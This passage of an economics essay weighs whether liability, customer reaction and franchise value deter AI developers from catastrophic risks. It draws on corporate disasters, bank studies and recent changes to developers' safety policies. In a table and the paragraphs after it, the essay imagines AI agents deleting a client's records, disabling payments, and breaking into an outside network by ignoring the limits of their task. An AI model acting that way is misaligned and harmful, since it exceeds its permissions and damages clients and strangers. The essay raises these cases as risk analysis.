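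PG&E settled for $25.5 billion, of which $13.5 billion went to a trust for the victims. Half of the trust's money came in PG&E shares, so the victims became some of the company's largest owners. The trust has paid them about 70% of the approved value of their claims. The old shareholders kept their shares, which were worth about a fifth as much when the company left bankruptcy as before the fire. PG&E could keep that much of its value because it had a legal monopoly, so the households it served couldn't switch to another network.

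In July 2013 a Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway train carrying crude oil rolled downhill into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. The railway had C$25 million of liability insurance, and the clean-up alone was expected to cost more than C$200 million. It filed for bankruptcy within weeks, and a buyer later paid about C$16 million for the business. About 25 other companies connected with the shipment, including oil companies and tank car lessors, paid most of a settlement fund of around C$450 million in return for protection from lawsuits. The Canadian and Quebec governments paid for much of the rest of the recovery.

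| Company | Value of the company | Cost of the disaster | Who paid the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO | ¥3.4 trillion | ¥23.4 trillion | The state, other utilities and electricity customers |
| PG&E | $25 billion | Over $30 billion, including the 2017 fires | The victims and their insurers, who accepted less than they had lost |
| Montreal, Maine and Atlantic | C$16 million, plus C$25 million of insurance | At least C$450 million | Other companies in the supply chain, and governments |

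The cases show who pays when a firm can't, but they are weaker evidence that the firm was careless because it couldn't pay. The railway case comes closest to showing this. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the railway's workshop had repaired the train's lead locomotive eight months earlier with an epoxy-like material that wasn't strong enough, because a standard repair would have taken more time and money. On the night of the disaster the engine caught fire, and once it was shut down, the air brakes lost pressure. A railway worth C$16 million had as much to lose from a C$50 million accident as from a C$450 million one, but its managers may have thought the repair would hold.

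### Could AI developers pay?

Trout asks whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion bill. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, not as an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost. In 2025 he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but that many start-ups could not. At the time, investors valued Mistral at about $6 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. Such companies mostly own algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which they can't easily sell to pay a debt, and California's ban on non-compete clauses makes it easy for the staff to leave.

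Trout thought that OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion, would not have the cash either, but might be able to raise it. Whether it could depends on what the company would be worth after the accident. Investors will provide $20 billion to save a company only if they expect it to be worth more than $20 billion after the bill is paid.

These valuations have risen quickly. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, 2026) gives OpenAI's value in March 2026 as $852 billion. Investors would refuse to cover $20 billion only if an accident destroyed more than 97% of that value. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, while a Reuters report of August 2026, citing an unnamed source, put it above $65 billion. A $20 billion bill would probably no longer bankrupt Anthropic, though it might still bankrupt Mistral and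 many smaller firms.

Trout concludes that being judgment-proof isn't the main thing distorting developers' incentives. As a test, he asks whether OpenAI's Sam Altman or xAI's Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times. He thinks they wouldn't, and that the race for market share matters more. He may be right about the race, but we can't learn much about the cap from his test. In the example at the start of this section, adding $80 billion to the $500 billion firm raises its spending on care by about $150 million a year, or 9%. Few people would notice that increase, even though the firm would still be spending less than half of what it should.

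In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) says no single AI firm could pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He therefore proposes that the rest of the industry cover what the responsible firm can't. The share of each bill that different companies could pay shows that Trout and Friedman mostly disagree about H.

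| Company's value | $20 billion (Trout's bill) | $125 billion (Katrina) | $5 trillion | $16 trillion (Covid in the US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion (Mistral in 2025) | 30% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| $852 billion (OpenAI in March 2026) | 100% | 100% | 17% | 5% |
| $3 trillion (a large technology company) | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |

Friedman was probably wrong, even in 2025, that a disaster on the scale of Katrina would cost more than an AI developer is worth, because Alphabet and Microsoft were worth trillions. He is right about a disaster on the scale of Covid, and no plausible rise in share prices would change that. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) takes a similar view of larger harms. It describes an "extreme judgment-proof problem", because the disasters it considers are too large to insure and might include human extinction, after which nobody could be held to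 account.

Smaller disasters are more likely, but this is weak support for Trout's later view because a rare disaster can still account for most of the expected harm. Say that a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident by 1 percentage point and the yearly chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by 0.09 points. The safeguard is about 11 times as likely to prevent the accident as the catastrophe, yet the catastrophe accounts for 90% of the expected harm it prevents. A $500 billion developer that would pay in full for the accident and lose everything in the catastrophe would bear only 19% of that harm. We therefore can't infer much about the developer's incentive to buy the safeguard from whether it is judgment-proof for its most likely accidents.

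These percentages also make the companies look better able to cover the harm than they are. A valuation of $852 billion is the price new investors paid per share multiplied by the number of shares, and nobody could sell the whole company at that price in the week after a catastrophe. If the disaster led governments to restrict AI, every developer's value would fall just when one of them needed to raise money.

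Victims may also sue a smaller company instead of a large developer. Many small firms build products on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and if the law holds the firm that deploys a system responsible, the developer has a reason to leave the riskiest uses to them. A start-up with $10 million in the bank might run an agent that controls part of a power grid. If the agent fails, its victims will be like the people of Lac-Mégantic, who had to seek most of their compensation from other companies because the railway was bankrupt.

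## Do customers leave a company that has harmed other people?

Economists have measured how far share prices fell after hundreds of frauds, recalls, plane crashes and chemical leaks. We can use these measurements to check the assumption that distrust would cost a developer 30% of its value after a catastrophe (f = 0.3).

### How economists measure a lost reputation

An event study measures how far a company's share price moved, beyond the market's movement, when news came out. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) did this in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* for 283 pollution cases that the *Wall Street Journal* reported between 1980 and 1991. They used 200 earlier trading days to estimate how each company's shares usually moved with the market, then predicted the return over the day of the first report and the day before it. They subtracted this prediction from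 the actual return.

Suppose shares in a company worth $10 billion fall 5% over those two days, when researchers would expect a 1% fall from the market's movement. The news has cost shareholders the other 4%, or $400 million. Researchers then subtract the costs they can estimate, such as fines, damages and clean-up. If those come to $250 million, the remaining $150 million is the reputational loss. It should reflect investors' expectation that customers, staff and lenders will offer the company worse terms.

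But the remainder also includes any loss the researchers did not estimate. A factory that has to give up a profitable illegal shortcut loses money even if every customer stays, and an event study may count that loss as lost reputation.

Xerox, one of Karpoff's examples, shows how hard it can be to work out how much a single company lost through damaged trust. In 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the photocopier maker $10 million for bringing forward about $3 billion of revenue, and in 2008 Xerox paid $670 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit. Both amounts were tiny beside the fall in its market value, from about $40 billion in 1999 to a few billion at the end of 2000. But the shares had lost more than half their value before Xerox disclosed accounting problems in Mexico in June 2000. It had botched a reorganisation of its sales force and was losing business to rivals,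 so much of the fall probably had nothing to do with trust. However, some of the bad results may have surfaced because Xerox was running out of accounting tricks.

Measuring share prices only on the days when news broke removes most of the unrelated decline, but it misses the effect of whatever investors already knew. Lott and colleagues found that shares fell by an average of 1.58% when a newspaper first reported an allegation and 1.92% when it first reported charges. When the first report was of a settlement, share prices didn't move. Investors also have to guess the eventual legal bill, which is difficult. A company's size, the type of pollution and who brought the case together explained only about 7% of the variation in fines and damages.

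These errors matter less in an average over hundreds of companies, as long as they don't all run in the same direction. The method also needs a share price. Wehrly's *Environmental violations, optimal deterrence, and reputational costs* had to leave out many polluters because they were city governments, and a similar study would have to leave out any AI developer whose shares don't trade publicly.

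### How far shares fall depends on who was hurt

Karpoff's survey of this research groups companies by the people they harmed, and the differences are large.

| What the company did | Whom it harmed | Average fall in share value | Part due to lost reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified its accounts | Investors and lenders | 38% | About two thirds |
| Cheated its customers | Customers | Small | Over half |
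| Had an air crash through its own or its pilot's error | Passengers | 1.68% in one day | Some |
| Broke environmental law | Neighbours and the public | About 1% | None that researchers can detect |

The figures for accounting fraud come from *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, discussed earlier. Lenders and shareholders rely on a company's accounts every time they deal with it, so false accounts give them an obvious reason to demand better terms.

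The evidence on product recalls is mixed. In 1985 Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that shareholders in drug companies and carmakers lost far more than the recalls cost. A later re-examination of the car recalls found little effect.

Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that an airline's shares fell after a crash if the airline was to blame, but didn't fall noticeably if it wasn't. Investors evidently consider whether a crash is a sign of how safe the airline's future flights will be. Higher insurance premiums explained part of the fall, and they attributed the rest to passengers' response. But shareholders' loss of 1.68% may be much smaller than the harm caused by the crash. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that shareholders lost far less after a fatal crash than it cost society.

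The clearest comparison comes from Britain, where regulators announced a case only once, at the end, together with the exact fine, so researchers don't have to guess the legal costs or choose among several news stories. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) found that financial firms' reputational losses were nearly nine times the fine. These losses followed misconduct that hurt customers or investors, but not misconduct that hurt third parties. An earlier version of the paper reported that a fine for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price, perhaps because investors had feared a larger fine. Since the investors, the kind of firm and the regulator were the same in both groups of cases, the difference is hard to explain by anything except who the victims were.

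### Pollution

Pollution is the best-studied case of companies harming strangers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, extended the 1999 study. They found that polluters' share values fell by about as much as their legal penalties, and fell further when the penalties were larger. They concluded that the law disciplines polluters and that reputation plays little part.

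According to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with data on penalties for 148. First reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69% on average. In the cases with penalty data, however, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, while share value fell by only 0.62%. Investors probably already expected some of those costs, particularly in cases that first reached the newspaper as settlements, which is a likelier explanation for the gap than a gain in the polluters' reputations. Without those cases, legal costs left about 20.5% of the fall unexplained, too little to distinguish from zero.

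Reputation may still have played a part. A fifth of a 1.6% fall is about 0.3% of a company's value, and a loss of that size could easily go undetected in such noisy data. For the $500 billion developer, that loss would be about $1.6 billion, compared with the $150 billion that the example assumes.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis for the original period and got the same result. In newer cases, they found smaller falls in share prices and still no significant reputational penalty on average. Fines had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value, so a typical polluter had less to fear from the courts than before, and lost business had not made up the difference.

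Event studies of other environmental news also find small effects. *Shareholders and the environment* (Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens, 2021) reviews more than 100 of them. Harmful events cut share values by about 2% on average, often temporarily, and the median fall was 0.6%. The paper concludes that falls this small are far from enough to discipline companies. If f were 2% instead of 30%, the safeguard in the example would be worth $9 million a year to the developer instead of $135 million. The 2% also includes the fall due to fines, so the part due to reputation is smaller.

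Most of these events were minor, though, such as a paper mill exceeding its permit. A developer that caused a catastrophe would probably face a much worse reaction.

### Why customers stay

Lott and colleagues give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream lose their catch, but they don't buy electroplating, so they can't take their business elsewhere. The company's customers can, but the dumping doesn't affect the plating they buy.

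A customer who leaves a company because it cheated her is protecting her own interests. If she leaves because of what happened to the fishermen, she pays for the move and may get worse plating, while losing one account hardly affects the company. She would have to care about the fishermen and believe that enough other customers would leave with her to make a difference. Some people do boycott companies for these reasons. But Klein and Leffler's mechanism is so dependable between a buyer and a seller because it doesn't require anyone to be generous.

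As the first section mentioned, customers might still leave a company that has harmed other people, because a company that is careless with strangers may also be careless with them. This depends on whether the two kinds of carelessness have a common cause. A refinery leak gives drivers no reason to think the petrol is bad, but a pilot's error gives passengers good reason to worry about the airline's training. The figures in the table fit this fairly well, since share prices fall after crashes that reveal something about the safety of later flights.

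### BP after Deepwater Horizon

BP's oil spill is a harder test than an ordinary pollution case because almost everyone heard about it and knew whom to blame. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and oil poured from the well for nearly three months.

Drivers bought less petrol from BP after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2020) compared BP's American petrol stations with others and found that, in the month after the spill, BP stations' margins fell by 2.9 cents a gallon and their sales volume by 4.2%. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the stations lost about 18% of their retail margins in the worst month.

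This is evidence that some customers will punish a company for harming strangers when switching brands is easy. But the punishment was small, and BP avoided most of it. Independent dealers owned nearly all of BP's American stations, so much of the loss fell on local businesses that had no part in the drilling. BP made most of its money by producing oil and gas, which it could sell on world markets to buyers who had no reason to care where it came from.

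BP stations also lost significantly less after the spill in areas with more exposure to "Beyond Petroleum", a campaign from 2000 to 2008 that presented BP as environmentally responsible. Chyn's explanation is that advertising "convinces consumers that negative events are accidental or bad luck". This is what Bayes' rule predicts for a trusted firm, as with the buyer who was still 91% sure of a developer after a catastrophe. But BP had gained this trust through advertising, not through its conduct, so a good reputation can protect even a careless company after an accident.

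Legal liability for the 2010 oil spill caused most of BP's loss in value. The company's shares more than halved by the end of June, then partly recovered. BP was worth about $190 billion on the day of the explosion and about $140 billion at the end of the year, a fall of $50 billion, and it set aside $40.9 billion in its 2010 accounts to pay for the spill. By this rough calculation, everything other than the bill, including any loss of reputation, reduced BP's value by about 5%. The true figure could be higher, because BP could deduct much of the cost from its taxes and other oil companies' shares had risen. It could also be zero, because the bill eventually passed $65 billion and investors may have expected that.

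The Brazilian mining company Vale is a similar case. In January 2019 its dam at Brumadinho collapsed and killed more than 250 people. Another dam, at a mine Vale part-owned, had collapsed in the same state little more than three years earlier. Vale's shares lost about a quarter of their value on the next trading day after the Brumadinho collapse but had recovered most of it by the end of the year. Steelmakers still needed iron ore, and its price rose partly because Vale had to close mines.

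### Boeing and CrowdStrike

If BP escaped a reputational penalty because its victims were not its customers, then Boeing and CrowdStrike should each have suffered a severe one, because their failures hurt their own customers.

In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Boeing's customers are airlines, and many people in the industry at first suspected the airline's maintenance and pilots. By the start of March 2019 Boeing's shares were worth more than before the crash. On 10 March a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Software that pushed the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor contributed to both crashes. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and it didn't carry passengers in the United States again until the end of 2020.

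Boeing's shares fell by 11% in the two trading days after the second 737 MAX crash. In January 2020 the company estimated that the crisis would cost more than $18 billion, much of it in compensation to airlines. Customers cancelled more than 600 orders in 2020, when the pandemic had also reduced air travel.

But most airlines stayed. Airbus, the only other maker of comparable aircraft, had orders for years ahead, so an airline that left Boeing would have faced a long wait and had to retrain its pilots and mechanics. In June 2019, while the whole fleet was grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of the aircraft. Boeing lost ground to Airbus for several years, and a door panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, but in 2025 Boeing took more orders than Airbus.

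The passengers had even less influence. They bought tickets from airlines, usually choosing by price and timetable, and few knew what kind of aircraft they would board. When Boeing settled a criminal charge with the US Justice Department in 2021, it agreed to pay $1.77 billion to its airline customers and $500 million to the families of the 346 people who died.

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion.

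The CrowdStrike outage had none of the features that weakened reputation in DuPont's case. The failure was visible at once, its cause was known within hours, and the victims were paying customers. CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value in about two weeks. That loss was roughly $30 billion, several times the estimated harm to those customers. But by early 2025 the shares had passed their old price. In the quarter after the outage, the company kept about 97% of its existing subscription revenue, less than half a percentage point below its earlier rate, although new sales slowed.

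Security software runs on every machine a company owns, so replacing it takes months and leaves gaps in protection. CrowdStrike also gave customers extra products free. Some customers may have reasonably judged that the humiliation would make CrowdStrike test its updates properly, and it did change how it released them. If so, their staying wasn't a failure of market discipline, because fear of another such outage may be keeping the company careful.

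| Company | Who was hurt | Fall in share value at first | What customers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Rig workers, Gulf residents and businesses | More than half in about ten weeks | Bought about 4% less petrol for a month |
| Boeing | Airlines and their passengers | 11% in two trading days | Cancelled hundreds of orders, but mostly stayed |
| CrowdStrike | Customers, and the people they served | More than a third in about two weeks | Almost all stayed |

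Three companies are too few to estimate f, and a different selection could include companies that never recovered, such as Takata. But these three suggest that f is large only when customers see a danger to themselves and are able to leave. BP's customers could leave easily but were in no danger, while Boeing's and CrowdStrike's customers had been hurt but found it expensive to leave.

### Which AI failures would drive customers away?

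An AI developer's customers would react most strongly to failures that threaten them.

| Failure | Who is hurt | What it tells other customers about their own risk |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a client's records | The client | A great deal |
| A support agent gives a client's customers false advice | Those customers, and then the client | A good deal |
| An agent breaks into an outside company's network | Strangers | Something, if the agent also has access to their own systems |
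| A model helps someone make a weapon | Strangers | Almost nothing |
| Agents disable payments across a continent | Strangers and customers together | A great deal |

Reputation should work best in the case of the deleted records, because every other client runs the same agent and can imagine losing its own records. Switching developers may also be easier than replacing an aircraft fleet, since some companies already use models from several developers. Companies that have built their software around one model are closer to the airlines' position.

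A model that helps someone build a weapon has done what its user asked, so a law firm that uses it to summarise contracts learns nothing about the quality of its summaries. Customers may even push the developer towards weaker safeguards. Blocking more questions about dangerous chemistry and biology means refusing some legitimate ones, and the scientists who pay for the service will regularly notice those refusals but not the attack they prevented.

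The attack on an outside network lies in between. BP's spill came from drilling, not from the petrol its customers bought, whereas an AI developer's customers buy the same product that did the damage. If an agent broke into a stranger's network because it ignored the limits on its task, a bank that has given the same agent access to its accounts should be worried. The bank might also fear a lawsuit if its own copy did the same to somebody else. This is probably the strongest argument that reputation would be a stronger deterrent in AI than in the chemical industry. But it requires customers to see the connection, and the developer has a strong incentive to tell them that the attack arose from unusual circumstances that don't apply to them.

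Suppose the $500 billion developer would lose 30% of its value after a catastrophe that harmed its customers, and 2% after one that harmed only strangers. A safeguard against each costs $50 million a year and is as effective as the one in the earlier example. The developer buys only the first, because the second is worth $9 million a year to it. If the two catastrophes would do equal harm, everyone else has as much reason to want the second safeguard as the first.

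The largest catastrophes would harm customers as well as other people, so the distinction between the two matters less. But customers can respond only to the part of the harm that concerns them, and in catastrophes this large, the company's size may limit the penalty more than customers' willingness to leave does.

### Staff, investors and officials

People other than customers may also punish a company for harming strangers. Engineers, for example, can refuse to work for a developer whose product has killed people. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. AI developers are unusually exposed to this pressure because much of their value lies in a few hundred researchers whom rivals would gladly hire.

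Companies seem to take the threat seriously. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues found that after a serious environmental violation, companies try to restore their reputation with consumers, employees and shareholders, typically in ways that don't benefit the people the violation hurt. Employees' concern may therefore do little to protect strangers, because a company may be able to satisfy its staff without repairing the damage.

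Event studies should already include all of these reactions. If pollution made it harder to hire or borrow, investors would expect lower profits and the shares would fall by more than the legal bill. On average, no such extra fall is detectable. Investors don't seem to punish companies for harming strangers either. According to Mirova's summary, polluters' share losses in the 2005 study were related to the eventual fine or damage award, but not to the type of harm or the cost of cleaning it up. Mirova also points out that the data end in 2000, before social media and the growth of sustainable investing, which could have made investors less forgiving. Share prices fell less in Brady and colleagues' newer cases, which gives little sign of such a change. But none of these studies contains many catastrophes, and engineers might well resign over a thousand deaths even if they would ignore a permit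 violation.

Government officials can do a company more damage than anyone else. The largest fall in market value that Lott and colleagues mention, 31% in two days, hit the waste company Rollins Environmental Services in 1985, when Louisiana announced that it would close one of the company's facilities. After the Gulf spill, the US government barred BP from new federal contracts for more than a year. Voters can press for such measures whether or not they are customers, so if harm to strangers did cost a developer a large part of its value, it would most likely be through officials. How much value officials could take away depends on their legal powers and on whether they would use them against a company whose models their own departments rely on.

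## Does a company with more to lose take fewer risks?

By September 2026 OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Such valuations could be good news for safety, since a company that expects decades of profit should be reluctant to gamble them on one release. A larger V does make every safeguard worth more to the firm. The safeguard that was worth $135 million a year to a $500 billion developer would be worth $378 million a year to one valued at $1.4 trillion. That is closer to its cost of $1 billion a year, but still well short of it.

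Economists have tested this idea most thoroughly on banks.

### Banks with something to lose

Governments insure bank deposits, so depositors have little reason to care what their bank does with the money. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) illustrates the danger with an imaginary FirstRisk Bank, which has few prospects and little capital (the owners' own money, which absorbs losses first). It lends to a risky start-up. If the start-up repays, the owners make a large profit, and if it defaults, the deposit insurer bears most of the loss. By luck, the start-up grows into the leader of its industry and remains a profitable client. The owners now have a valuable business to protect, so they stop making risky loans and put more capital into the bank.

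American law used to protect banks' profits by restricting competition. Banks could not operate across state lines, many states limited how many branches they could open, and regulators capped the interest they paid on deposits. These protections weakened from the 1970s onwards, while money market funds began to compete for savers' money. In the 1980s, bank failures rose to nearly 100 a year, the highest rate in fifty years.

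In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Keeley tested whether competition had made banks reckless by reducing their franchise value. According to his 1988 working paper, the sample was 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. He measured risk by how little capital a company held relative to its market value, and by how much interest it paid on deposits too large to be fully insured, since those depositors want compensation for risk. By both measures, risk rose as franchise values fell. The timing alone proves little because the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and very high interest rates, but Keeley could also compare banks with one another.

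Demsetz and her colleagues extended the test to 1986–94, with 938 yearly observations of more than 100 companies that held almost half of American banking assets. They estimated franchise value as the percentage by which a company's market value exceeded the cost of replacing its assets, so a bank worth $520 million with assets that would cost $500 million to replace had a franchise value of 4%. They measured risk by how much the company's share price moved from week to week over the following year. Among banks of similar size in similar local economies, each extra percentage point of franchise value went with about 3.6% less risk, so a bank with a franchise value of 5% was about 18% less risky than one with none. Within the same bank over time, each extra point went with 2.9% less risk, so the link doesn't simply reflect permanent differences between cautious and reckless banks.

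The valuable banks reduced their risk by holding more capital and spreading their loans across more kinds of borrower. They did not lend less or make fewer risky commercial loans. If AI developers behave like these banks, a valuable developer may build up cash, buy insurance and expand into other businesses, but still release the same model. Those precautions protect its shareholders but not the people the model might harm.

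Franchise value also seems to restrain risk-taking less as it grows. In *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, Furlong and Kwan (2005) found that it restrained banks strongly in the earlier part of 1986 to 2003, when it was low, and more weakly later, when it was much higher. They think this is partly because banks held more capital by then and were better supervised, so franchise value made less difference. The relationship hasn't disappeared, since more recent American data in *Bank Risk Taking* show that banks with more power in their deposit markets take significantly less credit risk. But we can't assume that AI developers will become steadily more careful as their valuations rise.

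### How competition erodes franchise value

In 2000, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, worked out how much franchise value a bank needs to resist gambling. The bank can make safe loans that return α, or take a gamble that returns γ with probability θ. If the gamble fails, the regulator closes the bank and the insurer pays the depositors. For a bank with no capital, their condition for staying safe comes down to

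V ≥ θ(γ − α)/(1 − θ)

Suppose safe loans return 8%, and a gamble returns 12% nine years in ten and loses half the money in the tenth. The gamble returns only 5.8% on average, but it earns the bank four extra points whenever it succeeds. The bank will choose the safe loans only if V is at least 36% of its deposits. If the bank values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's, V is that high only when its profit margin is at least 3.6 points a year, which means paying depositors no more than 4.4%. If competition forces it to pay 6%, its margin falls to 2 points, V falls to 20% of deposits, and gambling becomes the better choice for the bank.

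When competition is strong enough, every bank in the model gambles. A bank can't easily stay careful, because one that plans to gamble makes more on each deposit and can offer savers a better rate. An AI developer that skimps on safety could similarly use the savings to cut prices and take customers from more careful rivals.

In the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, many owners took more risks after their institutions lost value. These institutions, also called thrifts, mostly made mortgage loans. They lost much of their franchise value to competition, and rising interest rates then wiped out much of their capital. With little left to protect, these owners used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and other risky assets. Hellmann and colleagues put the losses at an estimated $180 billion, or 3.2% of a year's national output.

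Regulators often respond by making banks hold more capital. This puts more of the owners' money at risk, but capital is expensive, so it also lowers future profits and therefore V. Hellmann and colleagues show that for banks that care a lot about the future, the second effect can outweigh the first, so that a higher requirement makes gambling more attractive. They favour adding a cap on deposit rates, which protects banks' profits directly. But when American regulators capped rates in the 1960s and 1970s, banks competed in other ways, such as giving away toasters and opening branches. High margins might not reduce competition in AI either, because developers also compete to release the best model first.

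### Why a larger cushion may not deter a rare loss

Weekly share price movements are a poor measure of tail risk, though they capture ordinary risk well. A bank that sells insurance against a once-in-fifty-years crash collects steady fees, and its share price stays stable until the crash. The banking studies therefore provide the weakest evidence about rare, catastrophic losses, which matter most here.

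As with rare accidents, Hellmann's condition requires a much larger stake when failure is rare. A bank would need a franchise worth about ten times its deposits to resist a gamble that earns an extra percentage point a year and fails one year in 1,000.

*Capital Regulation and Tail Risk* (Perotti, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2011) makes the same point about capital. In its model, a bank chooses between a safe project and a risky one that usually does well, sometimes does rather badly and very occasionally loses everything. The main result is easier to see with two separate gambles. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and pays its depositors no interest. A safe asset returns $105. An ordinary gamble returns $115 or $94 with equal probability, averaging $104.50. A tail gamble returns $105.90 with 99% probability and otherwise nothing, averaging $104.84. Both gambles return less on average than the safe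 asset, but the owners don't bear losses beyond their capital.

| Owners' capital | Owners' average payoff: safe asset | Ordinary gamble | Tail gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $9.00 | $9.50 | $9.80 |
| $6 | $11.00 | $10.50 | $11.78 |
| $50 | $55.00 | $54.50 | $55.34 |
| $90 | $95.00 | $94.50 | $94.94 |

Capital of $6, the average in the banks that Demsetz and her colleagues studied, is enough to deter the ordinary gamble, but deterring the tail gamble takes about $84. Future profits would help, because the owners lose those as well, but in this example they count just like capital, so the two together must still total about $84. Perotti and colleagues likewise find that adding future profits to their model reduces risk-taking but leaves the main results in place.

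Perotti, Ratnovski and Vlahu also found that extra capital can encourage tail risk. A bank with barely enough capital fears even a moderate loss, which would push it below the legal minimum and force it to raise money on bad terms. A bank with plenty can absorb moderate losses, so it is freer to choose a strategy with a small chance of ruin. Their plain-language summary, *Tail risk* (2011), gives the example of UBS, a Swiss bank that lost its entire equity buffer on mortgage securities with the highest credit rating.

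The same could happen in AI. A start-up whose agent leaks a client's records may lose its next round of funding, so it has to find out what went wrong. A company worth a trillion dollars can pay the settlement and carry on. Its wealth protects it from the consequences of small failures, which might have made it cautious, but a catastrophe would still cost more than the company has.

### A release decision

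Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model a few months early, but this would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that does $5 trillion of harm. As before, the developer would lose 30% of its value after the catastrophe. Its expected loss is 0.001 × $150 billion, or $0.15 billion, so it releases the model. The expected harm to everyone is $5 billion, so the release does more harm than good on average unless other people gain at least $4 billion from having the model early.

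With these numbers, the developer would wait only if V were above $3.3 trillion. But a more valuable developer usually has more customers and so gains more from an early release. The developer releases early if the gain exceeds Δp × f × V, which here is 0.03% of its value, so a developer that is twice as valuable and gains twice as much makes the same choice. This weakens the argument that a company with more to lose takes fewer risks, because the gain from releasing early tends to grow with the company's value.

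Fear of a rival makes waiting look much worse. Suppose being overtaken would cost the developer half its value. If waiting adds even a 1 in 1,700 chance of that, the added expected cost equals the expected loss from the catastrophe, before counting the $1 billion. If waiting adds 10 percentage points to the chance, it costs $25 billion on average to avoid an expected loss of $0.15 billion.

A developer that expects to be overtaken has less to protect by being cautious, as does one whose harms come to light late. If it expects to be worth only $250 billion by the time of any catastrophe, its expected loss from releasing early falls to $75 million. The thrifts had the same problem, but an AI company can look very valuable to outsiders while its managers fear that the value will soon belong to somebody else.

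Trout thinks the race for market share also skews research, because work that wins customers gets more money than work that prevents accidents. He lists the hope of a government bailout, which he calls "charity hazard", as another general distortion. A developer whose models run public services might reasonably expect such help, as a large bank does.

If two rivals could agree to wait together, neither would risk being overtaken, so the $25 billion would no longer count. But waiting would still cost each firm $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.15 billion, and the agreement would give neither a reason to count the harm to other people.

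### What developers have promised

A developer that promises to pause is promising to give up the gain from moving early. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the old policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause if its models advanced faster than it could put the safeguards in place. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

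Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

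This is close to what the release example predicts. The pledge was easy to keep while a pause was unlikely to be needed, and Anthropic withdrew it when keeping it might have meant falling behind competitors. Anthropic cited competition in its explanation, so outsiders hardly need to infer the motive, although it described falling behind as a danger to the world as well as to itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with rules on outside review. These could help customers and regulators judge the company, which the old pledge did only if Anthropic ever had to act on it. But Anthropic sets the goals itself and reports on whether it has met them. In April 2026 it announced that it had achieved two goals and replaced one of them with more detailed goals. It issued four further versions of the policy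 between April and July. Some of the changes were minor clarifications, but a policy that a company can revise so easily doesn't commit it to much.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than a right to match competitors, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules, so the terms may not last.

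Under both companies' documents, a developer's caution can depend on what its least careful serious rival does. If several developers each reserve the right to relax their safeguards when another does, one careless release could lead all of them to do so.

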